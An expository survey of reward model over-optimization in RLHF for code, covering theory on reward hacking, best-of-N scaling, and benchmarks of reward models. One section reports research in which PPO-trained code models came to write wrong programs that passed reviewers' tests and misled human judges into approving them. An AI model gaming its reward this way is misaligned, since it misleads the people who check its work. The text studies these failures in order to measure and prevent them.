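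However, greedy decoding doesn't always produce the program that is sampled most often. Suppose a policy starts with a loop 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each complete program has a probability of 20%. The other 40% of the time, it starts with a recursive call and always writes the same program. Greedy decoding starts with the loop and produces one of the three loop programs, although the recursive program is twice as likely as any of them.

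Studies that compare greedy decoding with sampling disagree about how much the choice matters. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) reports that greedy decoding beat the average of several samples on most benchmarks, and that code and maths tasks were among the most affected by variation between samples. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) found that every sampling method could beat greedy decoding for Llama-2-7B on HumanEval. But greedy pass@1 was only 2.44%, or four problems, so this is weak evidence about a model that solves 80%. *EVALOOOP* (2025) found that greedy decoding and sampling performed almost identically across 13 models on a version of MBPP, but it measured how many rounds of generating and summarizing code a model could sustain, not pass@1.

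These studies compare decoding methods on the same model, but for PF-PPO we need to know whether switching from sampling to greedy decoding helps one trained policy more than the other. Measuring pass@1 on samples from both policies would answer this.

### When equal reward does imply equal pass@1

Some conditions make the inference safe. Suppose one reward model scores two policies on the same prompts, with the same decoding method for reward and pass@1, and with enough samples to ignore chance. Equal reward then implies equal pass@1 in either of these cases:

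- **Constant gap:** On each prompt, correct programs have the same mean reward under both policies, and so do incorrect ones. The gap between the two means is also the same on every prompt. If it is d, the difference in mean reward is d times the difference in pass@1.
- **Shared straight line:** Under both policies, a program with reward r has a probability a + b·r of being correct, with the same a and b. Pass@1 is then a + b times the mean reward.

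In the first case, d must not be zero. A perfectly calibrated reward, where, for example, 70% of programs with a reward of 0.7 work, satisfies the straight-line condition with a = 0 and b = 1. But the reward has to be calibrated for both trained policies. Checking calibration only on the SFT model isn't enough, because PPO changes which programs the policy writes.

### Why a good proxy can still mislead

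Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy reward can never make the true reward worse. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. Equal reward with unequal pass@1 doesn't meet this definition, because the proxy ranks the policies as tied. But a small change in reward can turn the tie into a reversal. If policy A's correct programs scored 0.69 instead of 0.70, its mean reward would be 0.612, below policy B's 0.62, even though A's pass@1 would still be 10 percentage points higher.

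"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves a theorem about any set that contains some policy together with every small change to its probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds because expected reward is linear in how often each response appears.

Suppose a reward model gives a neat correct program 0.9, an untidy correct program 0.5 and a broken program 0.2. It correctly ranks the broken program last. But a policy that writes the neat program 60% of the time and the broken one 40% of the time has a mean reward of 0.62, while a policy that always writes the untidy program is always correct and has a mean reward of only 0.5. To rule out every such reversal, the reward model would have to give all correct programs for a prompt the same score and all incorrect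 ones a single lower score, with the same gap on every prompt, which it can't do if it also rewards readability.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Text generation with a length limit fits these assumptions if the state is the text so far. The assumption about the set of policies is harder to meet, because even a model with 6.7 billion parameters can't adjust the probability of every possible program independently. There are vastly more possible programs than parameters.

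Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement, that the vectors recording how often each policy visits each state and action must not all lie on one line. Even when such a proxy exists, preference training may not find it. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. Their results show that a rise in reward doesn't guarantee a rise in correctness, but they don't show that the two usually diverge.

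A weaker guarantee is possible if the policy stays close to its starting point. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ on the starting policy's responses. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the average of π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x) − 1 over the new policy's responses. The bound holds because the proxy consists of a part that follows the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it. The square root is the most the policy could have gained from the uncorrelated part.

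In the earlier KL divergence example, a policy moved from writing two programs equally often to writing one of them 90% of the time. If it did so on every prompt, χ² would be 0.64. With a correlation of 0.5, reward would then have to rise by more than about 0.69 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in correctness.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a policy starts writing programs that were once rare. If the SFT model writes a program once in 1,000 attempts and the trained policy writes it half the time, χ² is about 249, even though the KL divergence is only about 2.8. The reward would then have to rise by almost 14 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore argue for penalizing χ² instead of KL divergence. Even with a small χ², the theorem only sets a minimum for each policy's improvement. Two policies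 with the same reward and the same χ² can exceed that minimum by different amounts.

A reward model with low average error can still be unsafe to optimize because it may badly overrate a rare program. If that program makes up one response in 1,000, the mistake barely affects the average error, but PPO can still make the program common. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in terms of regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy. It proves that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret if the data give every possible response some probability. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow high regret, and penalties for moving away from the starting policy don't remove the problem in general.

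### How two training runs can diverge

These results show that policies with equal reward and unequal correctness can exist, but not why training would produce them. One possible reason is that policy-gradient methods such as PPO favour responses that are already common. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified setting, the strength with which training pushes a response up or down is the response's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the current mean.

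Suppose a policy writes these programs for one problem:

| Program | Probability | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong | 0.50 | 0.6 | +0.060 |
| Correct | 0.05 | 0.9 | +0.021 |
| Other wrong programs | 0.45 | 0.3 | −0.081 |

The mean reward is 0.48. The correct program has the highest reward, but training initially reinforces the plausible wrong one almost three times as strongly because it is ten times as common. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around such mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time. They also find that some reward errors help, such as giving a mediocre response too low a reward, because the policy may then move past it sooner.

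This suggests another explanation for PF-PPO's results. When a plausible wrong program ranks in the middle of five responses, best-worst filtering drops it and best-random filtering selects it less often. The policy would then be less likely to get stuck on it, even if the reward model were as accurate in the middle range as elsewhere. The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler model than a neural network, so it shows only that this explanation is possible.

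*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers families of policies that differ only in how strongly they optimize a proxy reward. Under the paper's conditions, true reward either moves in one direction as optimization increases or changes direction exactly once. If proxy reward rises steadily along such a family, two of its members can't have equal proxy reward and different correctness. PPO-M and PF-PPO train on different selections of responses, so equal proxy reward need not mean equal correctness between them.

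### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A useful first step would be to sample several programs per problem from each final policy, then score and test the same programs. If PF-PPO's lead disappears when both policies are sampled, it came from decoding. If it remains, the difference in mean reward on each prompt splits exactly into

Δp·(m̄₁ − m̄₀) + p̄·Δm₁ + (1 − p̄)·Δm₀,

where Δ is the difference between the two policies and a bar marks their average. For policies A and B, treated as if they had answered a single prompt, A's higher correctness adds 0.035 to its reward relative to B's. The lower scores of its correct programs subtract 0.0075, and the lower scores of its incorrect programs subtract 0.0275. The total is zero.

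The split has to be done prompt by prompt. In the example with an easy and a hard problem, the overall m₀ falls from 0.35 under policy C to 0.30 under policy D, although no program's score changed. It falls because fewer of policy D's failures are on the hard problem, where failures score higher. A reader comparing only the overall averages would wrongly conclude that D's incorrect programs had become less convincing.

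Plotting correctness against reward separately for each trained policy would also help. If both policies follow the same curve, a different spread of rewards could explain the gap in correctness. If PPO-M's programs are less often correct at the same reward, the reward model overrates them relative to PF-PPO's, which would better support the paper's over-optimization explanation. Zhang and colleagues report neither this comparison nor the rewards of correct and incorrect programs for each method. They generated and tested 10 programs per HumanEval problem to study the reward model, and doing the same for two final policies would take 3,280 programs.

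## Experiments that track reward and true quality together

Over-optimization happens within one training run, when reward keeps rising after correctness has stopped improving. The PF-PPO result instead compares two runs with similar reward. Either can occur without the other, though people often conflate the two. If correctness rises and then falls while reward only rises, each level of reward in that run still corresponds to a single level of correctness. Two policies with the same reward can also differ in correctness while both are still improving.

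To detect either pattern, researchers need a measure of quality that training doesn't optimize. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an early attempt by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score no longer came with gains in the second's. This test can't reveal errors that both reward models make, such as scoring confident answers too highly because the labelers preferred them.

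### A reward model in the role of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the pattern much more closely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge responses at every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so the team used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality of the responses.

The gold model was the InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion parameters. It scored pairs of responses to general instructions, and the response with the higher score always counted as the preferred one. The team produced 100,000 of these comparisons, trained smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them, and kept the rest for validation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a 2023 paper that describes this design, explains that the gold model is usually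 much larger than the proxy because real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues then optimized against each proxy with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-N. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. (PF-PPO's best-of-N filter selects training data the same way.) For both methods, they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the KL divergence from the starting policy.

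For best-of-N, the team calculated the KL divergence directly from N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Choosing the best of 5 responses gives a KL divergence of 0.8, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives only 10.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

Proxy reward kept rising as optimization continued, while gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with two simple curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the starting policy's average reward set to 0, they are:

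- **Best-of-N:** R = d(α − β·d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how quickly gold reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimization lowers it.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at log d = α/β, which is about 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, so the decline is more gradual.

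The team chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it predicted the result of a later experiment with N up to 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward fell only after more optimization. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Policy size made little difference, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

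Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold reward then rises with proxy reward along a straight line whose slope is

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If proxy reward is gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. The other half comes from selecting responses that the noise happens to favor, which doesn't make gold reward fall. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

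*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods. Instead of gold reward, it used how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's responses to reference answers. The result suggests that the rise and fall in quality isn't specific to PPO. But the paper had no separate proxy reward to compare, so it can't show whether policies with equal reward differ in quality.

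### Best-of-N and PPO had similar curves

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. But the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. A policy's proxy reward therefore predicted its gold reward fairly well, whichever method had produced the policy.

This is in tension with the PF-PPO result. PPO-M and PF-PPO are much more alike than PPO and best-of-N, since both use PPO, the same starting model and the same reward model. If proxy reward predicts quality across very different methods, it should also predict it across two versions of PPO.

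One way to reconcile the results is to read "similar" as allowing for the difference that Zhang and colleagues found. In the gold experiment, PPO at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. The two curves were close but not identical. PF-PPO's lead on HumanEval may likewise correspond to a difference in mean reward too small to see on a chart.

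The gold model is also a different kind of standard from a set of tests. Gold and proxy models were both GPT-3 models, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's preference labels. If both give too high a score to wrong programs that come with convincing explanations, a policy that writes many such programs will score well on both, even though its programs would fail tests. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings.

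Their experiments with a KL penalty are a more direct exception. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but left the gold reward unchanged. Suppose that at some KL divergence, an unpenalized policy has a proxy reward of 1.0 and a penalized policy has one of 1.2, while both have a gold reward of 0.6. The unpenalized policy has to train further to reach a proxy reward of 1.2. If its gold reward is still rising, it will then have a higher gold reward than the penalized policy. So changing PPO's training objective altered the relation between reward and quality, and filtering the training data might do the same.

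Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL divergence. That conflicts with the experiment by Gao and colleagues, where the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. But they warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

Chance could also produce a gap between PPO-M and PF-PPO. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times on the same arithmetic puzzles, changing only the random seed. The reward depended on solving the puzzle, not on admitting that an attempt had failed. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of problems, and they varied even more in how often they admitted a failure, from 26% to 90% of the time.

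The admissions are analogous to the PF-PPO result in that training can leave one behaviour similar across runs while another varies widely. The spread in solved problems is a more practical warning. It came from a small model, a different task and a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so we can't use it to estimate how much PPO-M would vary. But Zhang and colleagues compared every filter with the same PPO-M baseline, so an unlucky baseline run could explain why all seven successful filters beat it.

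### Why more samples eventually hurt

Best-of-N shows over-optimization in its simplest form, because only the number of responses changes and the policy stays the same. Suppose a policy writes a correct program 20% of the time. In one response out of 1,000, it writes a wrong program that the reward model badly overrates. The reward model gives 0.8 to correct programs, 1.0 to the overrated program and 0.2 to all other wrong programs.

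| N | Average reward of the chosen program | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 67% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.7% |

When best-of-N draws only a few samples, the main risk is that none of them is correct. Once it draws thousands, the samples almost always include an incorrect program that the reward model scores above the correct ones, and best-of-N always chooses it. Reward keeps rising after correctness has peaked, so the peak isn't visible from reward alone.

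Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off mathematically. Their result depends on coverage, which describes how much probability the starting policy already gives to the responses of a better policy. For a better policy π*, they define the coverage coefficient as

C = the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses y from π*,

where π_ref is the starting policy. A large C means poor coverage. It is equal to the chi-squared divergence from the previous section plus 1. If π* writes only the starting policy's correct programs, in the same proportions, then C is 1 divided by the starting policy's chance of being correct. It is 5 for the policy in the table and would be 100 for a policy that is right 1% of the time.

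Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's responses, and R_max the highest possible reward. Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is large enough, the shortfall in true reward compared with π* is at most a constant times

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as those of π*. It shrinks more slowly when coverage is poor. The second term grows with N, because a low average error allows large errors on rare responses. If all of the error is on one response with probability 1/N, that error can be as large as ε√N without changing the average. N samples have about a 63% chance of including that response.

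The best N balances the two terms and, ignoring logarithms, is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving ε allows about 1.6 times as many samples. Developers rarely know C or ε, and the best N may differ from prompt to prompt.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of elementary school maths problems. As N increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. The results depended heavily on the quality of the reward model. With Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the policy and N = 8,192, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single response when it used a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, but raised it by between 4.1% and 13.1% with three larger reward models.

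Huang and colleagues also propose an alternative to best-of-N that penalizes chi-squared divergence, and they prove that its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. In their experiments, though, it often did no better than best-of-N. They suspect this is because their tasks had only right and wrong answers. Their theory implies that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal in that case.

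Sriraman and Block (2026) extend that favourable result in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen response beats one from a comparison policy. They prove that best-of-N is optimal with the right N if the reward model usually ranks pairs of responses correctly, though too large an N still causes over-optimization in their analysis.

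Huang and colleagues tested maths and multiple-choice questions, not code, but their argument applies to any task with rare, overrated answers. PF-PPO draws five responses per prompt, so the overrated program in the table would at first appear in only about 0.5% of these groups of five. PPO could still make it common over many updates.

### When wrong programs convince people

Over-optimization can also affect the people who check a model's work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek code model on problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges with about 34 tests each. They then asked people to judge its programs.

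The programming experiment gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model passed. The team used this rule instead of a learned reward model because they had too few human judgments to train one. They chose two easy tests because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people, while passing every test had a correlation of only 0.49.

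Ten students with Python experience judged programs from before and after PPO training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its APPS tests.

After the model was trained, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs' correctness barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems where both models' programs were wrong, they accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after. Nine of the ten students became less accurate, though they spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

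The trained model's wrong programs tended to have fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made them harder to check by reading. They also often passed all the students' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all those tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the first test a student wrote.

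Correctness stopped improving but did not fall as approval rose, so this is over-optimization only in the weaker sense. Wen and colleagues did not compare two policies with equal reward, but they did train another model with a reward for passing every APPS test. Its correctness improved, but human approval rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. Someone choosing between the two models by the increase in approval would have picked the one that hadn't become better at programming.

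Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized the study in detail in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They focus mainly on a separate experiment in which a model answered questions about long stories. The training software cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model received none of the story text. When Chandna and colleagues provided the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found reward rising at the expense of accuracy.

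They didn't repeat the programming experiment or any of the human evaluations, but they found similar flaws in the programming experiment's code. It cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Missing instructions could have held correctness down, and the token limit might have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. The model trained on every test did improve in correctness, so if it had the same limits, they can't fully explain why correctness failed to improve under the two-test reward. The limits could still have made the effect on human judgment larger.

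The programming result is still useful evidence that training on weak checks can produce wrong programs that pass other weak checks. It is weaker evidence about learned reward models, which might detect some of those mistakes but not others. The error rates also come from a small 2024 model and ten students without AI assistance, so they may not hold for newer models or for reviewers with better tools.

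## Tests of reward models on finished code

Researchers can check whether a reward model scores working code higher than broken code by running existing programs against tests and comparing the results with the model's scores. This takes less compute than training a policy, and the same programs can be used to test dozens of reward models.

### Ranking and calibration

The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy. Researchers pair a correct program with an incorrect one for the same problem and count how often the reward model scores the correct one higher, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

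AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is closely related to pairwise accuracy. The curve plots the share of correct programs with rewards above a threshold against the share of incorrect programs above it, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random correct program scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. For a single problem, AUC is therefore pairwise accuracy over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. If researchers pool several problems, AUC also compares programs written for different problems, whose rewards may not be comparable.

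Calibration is a different property, because it concerns the size of the scores and not just their order. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort n programs into groups with similar scores and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |a_b − s_b|,

where n_b is the number of programs in group b, a_b is the share of them that work, and s_b is their average score.

Suppose half the programs in a set work, and a reward model gives 0.95 to every working program and 0.85 to every broken one. Its pairwise accuracy is 100% and its AUC is 1. But its ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.45, because programs that score 0.85 never work. A reward model that gives every program 0.5 has an ECE of 0 but can't rank them.

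The perfect ranker would work for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Its mean reward is harder to interpret, because it rises only from 0.90 to 0.91 when a policy improves from 50% to 60% correct. Rescaling the scores would fix this for the perfect ranker, but not for a reward model whose errors differ between problems or policies. Those are the errors that let similar reward hide different pass@1.

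Most benchmarks of reward models measure ranking rather than calibration, partly because expected calibration error (ECE) requires probabilities, and a reward trained on comparisons has no natural zero.

The ranking measures also ignore pairs with the same test result. If a policy solves a problem 80% of the time, two of its programs for that problem are both correct 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Pairwise accuracy covers only the remaining 32%. PPO also learns from reward differences between two correct programs, and those differences must come from something other than correctness.

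### Choosing among 32 programs

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. For its correctness part, they had four language models answer problems from five existing benchmarks, with 32 responses per problem. The code problems came from MBPP Plus, a version of MBPP with more tests. They labelled every program by running it, then dropped problems where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's programs were correct.

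The models often wrote nearly the same program 32 times, so the team asked them to add comments explaining each part of the code. The programs therefore varied in presentation as well as in logic. These are some of the results on MBPP Plus:

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 74% | 0.71 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 68% | 0.66 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 0.60 |
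| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 58% | 0.57 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 49% | 0.51 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 44% | 0.46 |
| Baseline that prefers longer responses | 31% | 0.33 |

The baseline in the last row, always picking the shorter response, would have been right about two thirds of the time because the longer response was usually the broken one. Only OffsetBias clearly beats this baseline, and its developers trained it on data designed to reduce the biases of such evaluators. A preference for long, heavily commented answers could explain why some of the other models did no better than guessing, although PPE doesn't test this directly.

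Using a strong general-purpose model as the judge doesn't solve the problem either. When Frick and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the pairs, it picked the correct answer 86% of the time on competition maths but only 54% on code.

The team also used each reward model to pick the best of K programs, with K from 1 to 32. On MBPP Plus, many of the models over-optimized, meaning that beyond some point they became less likely to pick a working program as K increased.

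Frick and colleagues tested whether these measures predict the outcome of RLHF by running the whole process with nine reward models. They used each one to select preferred responses to 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those selections with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes. Accuracy on pairs that people had judged was the best predictor, and they report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their measures and the trained models' popularity.

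Accuracy on code predicted popularity much less well. In the published scores, the correlation between MBPP Plus accuracy and popularity was about 0.41, compared with 0.75 for the maths benchmark. With nine models, a correlation of 0.41 could easily be chance. InternLM2-7B, the worst of the nine on code, produced the third most popular model. Because the experiment measured popularity, it can't show whether a reward model that ranks code better leads to higher pass@1.

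### Working code against attractive presentation

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of presentation directly. Its code problems came from versions of HumanEval in several programming languages. GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and unit tests identified one correct and one incorrect response for 228 problems. GPT-4o then rewrote both responses so that each existed in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type.

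Each problem has three correct and three incorrect versions, which make nine pairs. The paper calls a pair "normal" if both responses have the same style, "easy" if the correct response is more elaborate, and "hard" if the incorrect one is. There are three pairs of each kind. The labels refer only to style, since the programming problem is the same in all nine pairs.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score of the nearly 40 reward models tested. In the three pairs where the incorrect response had the more elaborate style, it scored the correct response higher only 30.7% of the time. Its average over all nine pairs was 54.5%, so it averaged about 66% on the other six. Its bias toward elaborate answers was therefore often strong enough to outweigh correctness in its scores.

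The 20 reward models with the best overall scores had average accuracies of 50% to 59% on code, but scored 79% to 96% on recognizing safe responses.

Giving correctness its own score does not ensure that the score depends only on correctness. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores for right and wrong code overlapped heavily.

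Liu and colleagues also compared four reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench with the performance of policies that other researchers had trained against them using PPO. Across maths, code and safety tasks combined, the correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07). This provides very little evidence about code, because the figure pools all three kinds of task and the four reward models' average accuracies on code were all between 49.5% and 51.9%.

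### Correctness, readability and three other criteria

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, May 2026) introduced a much larger benchmark for code, with about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages. It covers five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. More than half of the pairs test correctness. Many of those consist of human-written code before and after a bug fix, some of it from programming contests. Most of the readability pairs come from GitHub, and the preferred version is the code after a developer cleaned it up.

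Existing reward models did far better on correctness than on anything else, and every one in the main comparison scored higher on correctness than on readability. Several got 86% to 89% of the correctness pairs right, but none exceeded 76% on readability or 68% on speed.

This is compatible with the RM-Bench results because the two benchmarks measure different aspects of presentation. RM-Bench varies the length and formatting of a response, while *Themis* tests whether a reward model can identify which of two pieces of code is easier to maintain. A reward model can favor headings and long explanations without being able to recognize maintainable code. *Themis* also has no pairs in which one piece of code is more readable and the other is more correct, so it can't show which quality a reward model favors when they conflict.

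Paul and colleagues then trained their own reward models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on more than 350,000 code preferences. A developer can tell these models which criterion to judge by. The team also tested how well reward models rank 40 programs for the same contest problem, all written by language models. Hits@10 measures how reliably fully correct programs appear among the ten with the highest scores, and rank correlation measures how closely the scores follow the test results. A last test used pairs that researchers had altered with tricks meant to fool a judge. The last three columns are for Python:

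| Reward model | Correctness pairs | Readability pairs | Hits@10 | Rank correlation | Altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 75.5% | 29.3% | 0.13 | 54.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 75.1% | 91.4% | 0.39 | 57.7% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 73.5% | 96.4% | 0.44 | 75.4% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 86.1% | 96.3% | 0.44 | 74.5% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 87.6% | 97.4% | 0.50 | 83.0% |

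The first three reward models have nearly the same accuracy on correctness pairs, but Athene is far worse at finding working programs among 40. A developer who compared only pairwise accuracy would see no reason to avoid Athene.

The Themis models have an advantage on the benchmark because their training data and much of the benchmark come from the same method of collecting GitHub changes, although from different repositories and time periods. Themis-RM-8B only ties with CodeScaler-8B, a model specialized for correctness, on ranking contest programs, where that advantage is smaller. The 32B model is the best on every test in the table, but its scores have a correlation of only 0.50 with the test results.

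A reward model can score well above chance on correctness partly by judging something else, which makes a high accuracy hard to interpret. In one of the paper's smaller experiments, the team trained an 8B version of the reward model with code preferences that were all about readability, and it still picked the working program in 76.6% of the correctness pairs. Some of this accuracy probably comes from the underlying language model's knowledge, but the result also suggests that better-written code tends to be the correct code in these pairs.

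### The same reward models on three benchmarks

For three reward models, all of these studies give a pairwise accuracy on correct and incorrect code, and it varies enormously:

| Reward model | PPE (MBPP Plus) | RM-Bench (code) | Themis (correctness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 74% | 53% | 80% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 58% | 57% | 81% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 44% | 50% | 79% |

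The most likely explanation is that the pairs come from different sources. A program looks almost the same before and after a bug fix, so presentation is unlikely to mislead the reward model. In PPE and RM-Bench, a language model wrote both programs, and they can differ in length, comments and explanation as well as correctness. During PPO, the reward model also scores programs from a single language model, so the lower figures are probably closer to its accuracy there. They reflect errors like the high reward given to the fraction-to-decimal program despite its misplaced parenthesis.

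These three models date from 2024, and the table above shows that newer ones can rank contest programs well. But the alterations still often mislead Skywork's newer 8B model, which scores 57.7% on the altered pairs.

### Harder problems and nearly correct programs

There is less evidence on how accuracy changes with problem difficulty. The reward model of Zhang and colleagues did worse on LeetCode problems, and *Themis* also suggests that accuracy falls with difficulty. It includes pairs in which one program passes most but not all of its tests, and most reward models couldn't reliably distinguish degrees of partial correctness. There are only 37 of these pairs, so each one changes accuracy by almost 3 percentage points. Most reward models also did much worse on bug fixes from GitHub than on contest code, which suggests that accuracy falls on unfamiliar code as well as on difficult code.

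PPE offers an indirect test because its four language models differ in strength. Each of its 13 reward models had a lower average AUC across all five benchmarks on responses from GPT-4o mini than on responses from either of two smaller open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For Athene-RM-70B, AUC was 0.65 on GPT-4o mini's responses and 0.71 on those from the two smaller models.

A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. But the problems it is tested on are also harder, because PPE keeps only those that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The comparison can't separate these two effects. Either is a concern for RLHF, because a policy that improves during training will make fewer obvious mistakes, and the problems it still fails will be the harder ones.

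### Programs that appear only during training

All these benchmarks use programs from fixed sources, but training changes which programs the policy writes. Pairwise accuracy depends on the programs as well as the reward model. Suppose 95% of a policy's wrong programs are obviously broken, and the reward model always scores them below correct ones. The other 5% are polished, and the reward model always scores them above correct ones. Its pairwise accuracy is 95%. PPO will shift the policy's wrong programs from obviously broken to polished. Once 60% of them are polished, accuracy is down to 40%, although the reward model hasn't changed.

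Choosing among many samples covers part of this shift, because it selects responses that the reward model scores highly. It seems to move the distribution less than PPO does, although Frick and colleagues argue that 32 samples move it about as far. The formula from the previous section gives a KL divergence of about 2.5 for the best of 32, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. The altered pairs in *Themis* differ more from ordinary code, but people chose the alterations in advance, and a policy may find others.

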